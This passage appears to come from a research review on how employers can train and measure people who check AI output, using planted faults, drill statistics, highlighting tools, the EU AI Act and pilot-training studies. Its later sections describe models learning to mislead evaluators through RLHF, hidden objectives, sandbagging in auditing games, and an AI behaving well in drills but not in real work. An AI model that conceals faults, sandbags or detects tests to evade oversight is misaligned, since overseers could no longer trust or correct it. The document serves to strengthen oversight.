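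The employer's own past errors are a good source of realistic faults, although they don't include errors that nobody found. Asking a model to write the faults is cheaper, but a model trying to mislead may make different mistakes from one trying to help. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the model's style, much as airport screeners can tell that some weapons in their X-ray images are fake because they are badly projected.

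### Announcing drills and keeping them safe

Employers should probably tell reviewers that drills happen but not when. Airport screeners work on this basis, and staff who discover a secret programme may lose trust in their employer. Announcing the drills makes people more careful, which is part of the purpose if the drills are permanent. In a one-off measurement of normal behaviour, it would make reviewers look better than they are.

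Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in agents' output, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The evidence they cite comes from airport screening. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. They also point to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people try to score well on it. A reviewer whose pay depends on catching planted faults has a reason to learn what planted faults look like, or to reject anything doubtful.

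In live work, the software has to remove every planted fault, whether or not the reviewer catches it. As at airports, it could record the reviewer's decision, restore the original version and send that back for review, in case it contains a real fault. All of this should happen before anyone can use the output. If an action can't be undone, the drill should either show a dangerous command but run a harmless one, as Anthropic did in its test of permission prompts, or take place in a separate copy of the system.

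Reviewers need prompt feedback on the faults they catch as well as those they miss. Telling them only that they missed a fault may not be enough. In one Python task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero. In 23 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, people did only general checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant. A useful debriefing would show these reviewers a test that exposes the fault and explain how to read the result.

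### Ten planted faults a week

Suppose a reviewer sees 500 outputs a week, one of which has a real fault. If the employer plants faults in ten of the sound ones, the share of faulty outputs rises from 0.2% to about 2.2%, which is still low enough for people to miss many of them. To match the one-in-six rate in the letter-search experiments, the employer would have to plant more than 80 a week. Planting ten a week is therefore more promising for measuring performance than for keeping people alert.

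Even as a measurement, one week of drills is imprecise. If the reviewer catches 7 of the 10 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from roughly 35% to 93%. After ten weeks, catching 70 of 100 would narrow it to about 60% to 79%.

Judging individuals on their weekly scores would be unfair. Suppose a manager sends anyone who catches five or fewer of the week's ten planted faults for retraining. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 70% has a 15% chance of being sent in any one week, and about an 80% chance of being sent at least once in ten weeks. A reviewer who catches only half of all faults would still pass in 38% of weeks. If a single miss triggered retraining, even someone who catches 90% of faults would have to retrain after about two weeks in three.

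Planting more faults makes the results more reliable, but only slowly. To distinguish reliably between reviewers with true catch rates of 70% and 80%, the employer would need nearly 300 planted faults for each reviewer, which would take almost seven months at ten a week. Buser and colleagues use a standard formula to predict how reliability grows with the length of a test. If a test has reliability r, one k times as long has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If 100 planted faults gave a reliability of 0.7, as they roughly did at the airport, it would take about 170 to reach the 0.8 recommended for judging individuals. Reaching 0.9 would take about 390, or 39 weeks of drills. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the reviewer's skill may have changed.

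A team score is much more practical. Ten reviewers would face 100 planted faults between them in a week, enough for a fairly precise estimate of the team's catch rate. This works best if the reviewers get different faults, because if all ten see the same ten, the result will depend heavily on how hard those faults happen to be.

The reviewer's false alarms matter too. At a rate of 2%, the reviewer would reject about 10 of the 489 sound outputs. The table compares this reviewer with a more suspicious colleague.

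| Reviewer | Planted faults caught | Sound outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 7 of 10 | about 10 (2%) | 2.6 |
| Suspicious colleague | 9 of 10 | about 49 (10%) | 2.6 |

The colleague scores higher on the drill but is no better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. An employer who rewarded the higher catch rate would also be rewarding 39 extra wrong rejections a week. To score false alarms, someone has to re-examine the outputs reviewers reject and decide whether they were faulty. For the first reviewer, that means checking only about 11 outputs a week besides the planted ones, so there is little reason to skip it.

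These numbers also give a rough idea of how much time the drill takes for each extra real fault caught. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to write, remove and discuss each planted fault, or two and a half hours a week. If the drill raises the catch rate for real faults from 50% to 70%, the reviewer will catch one more real fault every five weeks, for 12.5 hours of work. If the drill also raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%, the reviewer will wrongly reject about five more outputs a week. At 15 minutes each, these bring the total to almost 19 hours per extra fault caught. But a gain of 20 percentage points may be optimistic. With a gain of 6 points, about the gain from planted targets in one of the letter-search experiments, the total would be over 60 hours. Preventing a wrong cancer diagnosis or a deleted database would justify that time, but most faults in office documents take far less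 time to fix.

### Deciding first

Besides running drills, an employer can encourage proper checking by having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested measures of this kind, known as cognitive forcing, which make people think about a problem instead of just accepting a suggestion. According to Blanchard and colleagues, participants made decisions about nutrition with an AI whose suggestions were sometimes wrong. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the measures reduced overreliance, but people rated them less favourably than interfaces that took less effort. An employer who chose software by user satisfaction might therefore reject the version that better reduces overreliance.

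Having people decide before they see the AI's answer records what they would have done alone, which a reliance drill needs in order to separate overreliance from ignorance. Mitchell and colleagues add that it leaves a record for later audits. Deciding first does not guarantee that people will keep a right answer, since the general practitioners in Goddard's experiment chose their own prescriptions first and still gave up some right ones.

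The method suits a diagnosis better than a large piece of code, because a programmer who writes the program first doesn't need the agent. The programmer could instead write down a few cases the code must handle, such as a charge followed by a refund, before looking at the agent's code. This would take much less time, but no experiment described here has tested it.

### Highlighting likely errors

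Software can also point reviewers to the passages most likely to be wrong. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* describes a field experiment in which the consulting firm Accenture and researchers from MIT tested this with 140 of Accenture's research staff. Participants had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles with a language model's help. Orange marked statements that might be untrue, blue showed information from the prompt that the model had left out, and purple marked text that matched the prompt or other sources. One group saw all three colours, one saw two and one saw none.

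*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that the group with all three colours found more errors and omissions but took longer. The group that saw only possible errors and omissions highlighted had the best balance of accuracy and speed. The researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, reports that such highlighting can improve accuracy without significantly increasing the time taken.

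This is encouraging evidence from professionals, but neither Stackpole nor Chakraborty gives the size of the improvement. Accenture developed the tool, and Chakraborty is the company's chief responsible AI officer. People who saw the highlighting were no more likely than others to say they had become more aware of which errors to look for. They may have found more errors only while the software was highlighting them.

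Highlighting may fail to improve accuracy, or may make unmarked errors look safe, as with the uncertainty markings on medical answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly found that people spotted errors faster and felt more confident when an interface displayed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An employer who adopts highlighting could run drills in which the software leaves some planted faults unmarked, to see whether reviewers still find them.

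### Asking for fewer approvals

The third alternative is to give reviewers less to review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what an agent may do without approval, grouping related actions into one review, and letting software check anything that doesn't need human judgement. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes mainly from how users of coding agents treat commands and plans. A trial that randomly assigned people to review either every action or only high-stakes ones would be more convincing.

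Suppose software took over 400 of the reviewer's 500 weekly outputs, and the one real fault was among the remaining 100. The reviewer could spend five times as long on each output, and ten planted faults would raise prevalence to 11% instead of 2.2%. This would bring the drill much closer to the conditions in which planted targets have worked. But the real fault could instead be among the 400 outputs that nobody reads.

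Some outputs may not be worth checking, as the earlier break-even calculation showed. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar threshold that also accounts for repair time. If checking an output takes 5 minutes on average, repairing a fault takes 10 minutes and missing one wastes 600 minutes, checking is worthwhile only if the share of faulty outputs is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

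Only 0.2% of the outputs in the example are faulty, so on the example's figures it isn't worth checking them or training a reviewer to do so. At that fault rate, checking is worthwhile only if a missed fault wastes more than about 42 hours. An employer should therefore decide which outputs need a human reviewer before spending money on drills.

An employer also needs evidence before it stops checking. If it checks a number of outputs and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below roughly three divided by that number. To show that the rate is under 0.85%, it would need to check 352 outputs without finding a fault, and its reviewers would have to be good enough to catch any that were there. Planted faults can test whether the reviewers are that good.

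### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced", as quoted by Hunter and colleagues. Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output and to disregard or override it, according to Mitchell and colleagues' summary. Hunter and colleagues see this as a legal reason to run reliance drills. But being aware of a tendency is a much lower standard than catching errors. The lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell missed errors even though their training had warned them to trust nothing.

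These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, including Article 14. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028.

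A separate duty already requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes. Neither provision requires employers to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

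## Does practice carry over to faults nobody rehearsed, or that the AI hides?

An employer can plant only faults that somebody has thought of. The most serious misbehaviour may be of a new kind, or the AI may hide it. Drills help in those cases only if what reviewers learn from known faults carries over. It carried over poorly in the Berlin experiments, where students who had trained with missed alarms were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. There is more evidence from aviation, where pilots regularly rehearse emergencies that may look quite different when they happen.

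### Pilots who had practised the emergency

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The emergencies were a stall, wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised in training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

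These pilots performed poorly even though they knew what to do in a stall. Geven's explanation is that standard drills don't include practice in recognising an emergency in its many forms. Someone reviewing an AI's work could have the same gap. A reviewer who has learned to look up every citation may catch a court case that doesn't exist, but miss a real case cited for something the judge never said. Another possible explanation, raised in the review, is that surprise or fright made the pilots perform worse, and more practice at recognition might not fix that. Casner and colleagues didn't train anyone, so their results can't show whether different training would have helped.

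A later experiment in the Netherlands did compare two kinds of training. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 practice runs in a simulated light aircraft, with an engine or rudder failure in each run. Ten knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and they flew the same runs repeatedly. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. For them, the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing, and they got the explanation after their first attempt to cope.

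Both groups then faced two surprises. In one, the speed indicator gave false readings, a fault neither group had practised. In the other, the right engine lost power and then the rudder lost most of its effect, two failures the pilots had practised only separately.

| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway after the double failure | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average time to identify the engine failure | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |
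| Average time to identify the rudder failure | 11 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Average time to identify the false speed readings | 118 seconds | 136 seconds |

The difference in landings is very large for half an hour of practice, but the differences in the other three rows could all be due to chance, and some pilots never named the failure. Varied practice clearly helped pilots control a damaged aircraft, but whether it helped them work out what was wrong is much less clear. An overseer who has to repair a live system needs both abilities, while one who only has to reject bad output mainly needs to be able to work out what is wrong.

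The experiment also gives little reason to think that varied practice prepares people for kinds of failure they have never encountered. The pilots gained most when familiar failures appeared in a new combination. With ten people in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit in handling the false speed readings. The tests came straight after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show how long the advantage lasts.

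### Varying the planted faults

This suggests that someone training people to review an AI's work should vary where a fault appears, what surrounds it and which other faults accompany it. A programmer who has found a missing security check on a login page could next meet one in the payment system, and later one alongside a false report that all the tests passed. The trainer should also mix the types of fault and not reveal which type is coming. Casner similarly advised airlines: "Don't just practice emergencies in one way."

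Varied drills may look worse during training. In the Dutch experiment, pilots with varied practice took longer to identify failures in training than pilots who knew what to expect. An employer comparing two programmes by drill scores could therefore choose the one that prepares people less well.

A better comparison would test reviewers on a type of fault left out of their training. They could train on wrong figures and false claims about tests, then review outputs that leave out a necessary step. If they caught more of these omissions than untrained reviewers did, without raising more false alarms, their training would have carried over. None of the experiments on AI output described here has done this.

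The reason a reviewer rejects something also matters. Someone who rejects a faulty proof because it looks clumsy will miss the next faulty proof if it looks elegant. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that most research on helping people oversee AI has scored only whether a judge reached the right verdict. They argue that without knowing which errors the judge found, we can't be as confident that a method will work on other problems.

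Recchia and colleagues built a collection of long answers to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and other fields, with experts' notes on the errors. Some errors are deliberate, while others come from questions selected because AI models got them wrong. One set of coding examples contains arguments in which the verdict on a program is right but the reason given is wrong. The collection is meant for testing AI models, but a trainer could use similar material with people. The errors that AI models made on their own would be especially useful, because they don't depend on what the trainer can imagine.

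### Wrong answers that persuade

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs that would get high ratings. Usually a second model, trained to imitate the human ratings, does most of the scoring. If people rate some wrong answers highly, this process can reward the model for sounding right.

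In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to mislead their evaluators. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. In the story task, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements.

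RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it greatly reduced the share of wrong outputs that people caught. The story task appears twice in the table, once for each of the two scoring models tried.

| Task | Wrong outputs caught before RLHF | Wrong outputs caught after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, scorer trained for this task | 59% | 35% |
| Stories, scorer trained on general preferences | 53% | 30% |
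| Programming | 70% | 52% |

In the first version of the story task, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers after RLHF, which is worse than chance. On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests on them. In signal detection terms, the evidence available to evaluators got worse, but their effort didn't drop.

The finding is weaker evidence about how developers train models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories off early during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The scoring model didn't see the story at all. Training could therefore still teach the model to give convincing answers, but rarely correct ones.

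When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They found no sign that the model's scores were rising while its answers became less accurate. They had the computing budget to correct only one of the three versions, and they did not repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, the code had also cut off about a third of the problems, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect there. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check everything.

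The 2024 result is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues still think the risk is real in principle, and say that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in deployed systems. Whatever caused the change in the models, the experiment is still informative about overseers, because people who were fairly good at catching one model's errors became much worse when the errors became more persuasive.

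More recent research suggests fluent answers also make people less critical. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who read well-structured answers from language models tended to fill in gaps themselves and treat speculative claims as reasonable. They often skimmed or matched keywords, and struggled to spot contradictions and subtle biases. The study didn't compare more and less persuasive models, so it can't show how much fluency itself contributed.

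### How honest errors can teach the wrong cues

The evaluators in Wen's experiment had sensible ways of finding mistakes. In the story task, wrong answers from the original model often contradicted themselves, arguing first for one option and then for the other. In the programming task, evaluators looked for lines likely to crash in unusual cases, and wrong programs typically failed the first test the evaluators ran. After RLHF, wrong answers were more consistent, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

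A reviewer with long experience of the first model would have learned to rely on these signs. Suppose 60% of its wrong answers contradict themselves, compared with 5% of its right ones. A reviewer who rejects every answer with a contradiction catches 60% of the errors and has a d′ of about 1.9. If a new model contradicts itself in only 10% of its wrong answers, and still in 5% of its right ones, the same reviewer with the same skill and effort catches 10% of the errors, and d′ falls to about 0.4.

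Experience could also make reviewers too confident in the answers they accept, because they have learned to find consistency reassuring and it is a much weaker sign of a correct answer in the new model. If one answer in five is wrong, an answer without a contradiction has about a 10% chance of being wrong if it comes from the first model and a 19% chance if it comes from the new one.

Experience with an AI system can become less useful for catching its mistakes even when the system is honest. Developers fix the mistakes that users notice and report, so the ones that remain are increasingly those users don't notice. Fewer mistakes may still get through overall. If a system conceals its misbehaviour, there is no reason to expect even the total number of misses to fall.

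Reviewers can protect themselves by relying less on how an answer looks and more on evidence the AI did not supply. This takes time, and a quick check may not be enough. Wen's evaluators ran their own tests, but in a pilot study people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. The dataset's own tests, an average of 34 per problem, exposed errors that the evaluators' tests had missed. Evaluators given a story of several thousand words had only three minutes, far too little to read it all, so they might have done much better with more time.

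Help from another AI could save some of that time, but its value may change as people gain experience. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, even showing raters only search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy once they had practised. An employer who found that such help worked for new reviewers would have to test it again once those reviewers had gained experience.

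### Searching for a hidden objective

Some researchers rehearse for concealed misbehaviour with exercises called auditing games. One group trains an AI model to have a hidden objective or to hide its abilities, and another group investigates the model without knowing what the first did. The investigators can question the model at length and, in some games, examine its internal workings, which a reviewer who judges one output at a time cannot do.

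In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek approval from the scoring models used in training, even by exploiting the scoring models' mistakes. Four teams investigated it, and the three that could examine its internal parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model messages and read its replies, roughly as an ordinary user can. Access probably mattered a great deal, but because only one team had such limited access, the exercise can't separate the effect of access from the team's skill.

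*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder game, in which investigators could not reliably tell which of ten models were hiding their abilities by deliberately performing badly on tests. Several methods looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were doing this. The paper warns that the methods' later success is not strong evidence that they would have worked during the game. The 747 pilots' perfect performance on problems they already knew is a reason to take this warning seriously.

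Neither exercise measured whether investigators improve with practice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* had only one team of investigators, who could not repeat a blind round once they knew the answers, so the researchers could not estimate a detection rate. Ten models are also too few to separate skill from luck, since a team that flipped a coin for each one would have about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right.

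Measuring improvement would take a much larger study. Suppose practice raised the share of hidden objectives that teams find from 50% to 70%. Researchers would need about 90 investigations before practice and 90 after to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standard. Each investigation would require a model the team had not seen, and possibly days of work. Automated investigators could easily repeat such games, but people were still better at detection as of December 2025, according to the sandbagging paper. That may have changed since, and automated results would not show whether people learn.

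Even when there is good evidence that a team has improved, it might have learned only how its colleagues tend to hide faults. To test for this, one group of researchers could build the practice models and a separate group, using different methods, could build the models for the final test.

### If the AI can tell a drill from real work

A system that misbehaves deliberately might detect when people are testing it, behave well in every drill, and misbehave only in real work. Its clean record in drills would be weak evidence that it is trustworthy, because a trustworthy system would have the same record.

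This objection is strongest against tests of the AI itself. In many drills for overseers, software changes an output after the AI has finished, so the AI can't distort the result. The score is then a fair measure of how well the reviewer catches that kind of fault. The objection has more force when an investigator instructs the model to mislead, because the instruction itself gives the model evidence that the situation is unusual.

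But a fair score on planted faults can still be a poor guide to concealed ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of familiar faults and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and nine in ten planted faults are familiar. The reviewer will score 83%. If the AI's accidental errors are familiar and unfamiliar in the same proportions, the reviewer should catch about 83% of those too. But if the AI misbehaves only in unfamiliar ways, the reviewer will catch 20% of the misbehaviour, about a quarter of what the score suggested.

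One way to address this is to make drills more realistic. If a system can't tell drills from real work, it can't save its misbehaviour for real work, and frequent drills give it more chances to be caught. However, designers can't be sure that a system has missed every difference. Human screeners notice flaws in many of the fake threats used at airports, and an AI may notice differences that people don't. Good behaviour in a drill is therefore weaker evidence than misbehaviour, which shows that something is wrong whether or not the system recognised the test.

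A second reply is to have experts closely study a random sample of real outputs after the work is finished, so the system has no drill to recognise. Suppose they examine 5% of all outputs and recognise 80% of the concealed faults in them. They would then have a 4% chance of finding any particular fault, but about an 87% chance of finding at least one if the system hides 50. Finding one could prompt a wider investigation.

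Random examination is therefore much better at exposing a pattern than at preventing a single disaster. It also works only if the fault leaves evidence that the experts can recognise. When an action could do irreversible harm, an organisation can't rely on finding the problem later, so it has to restrict what the system can do or require checks before the action that don't all depend on the same reviewer noticing the same signs.
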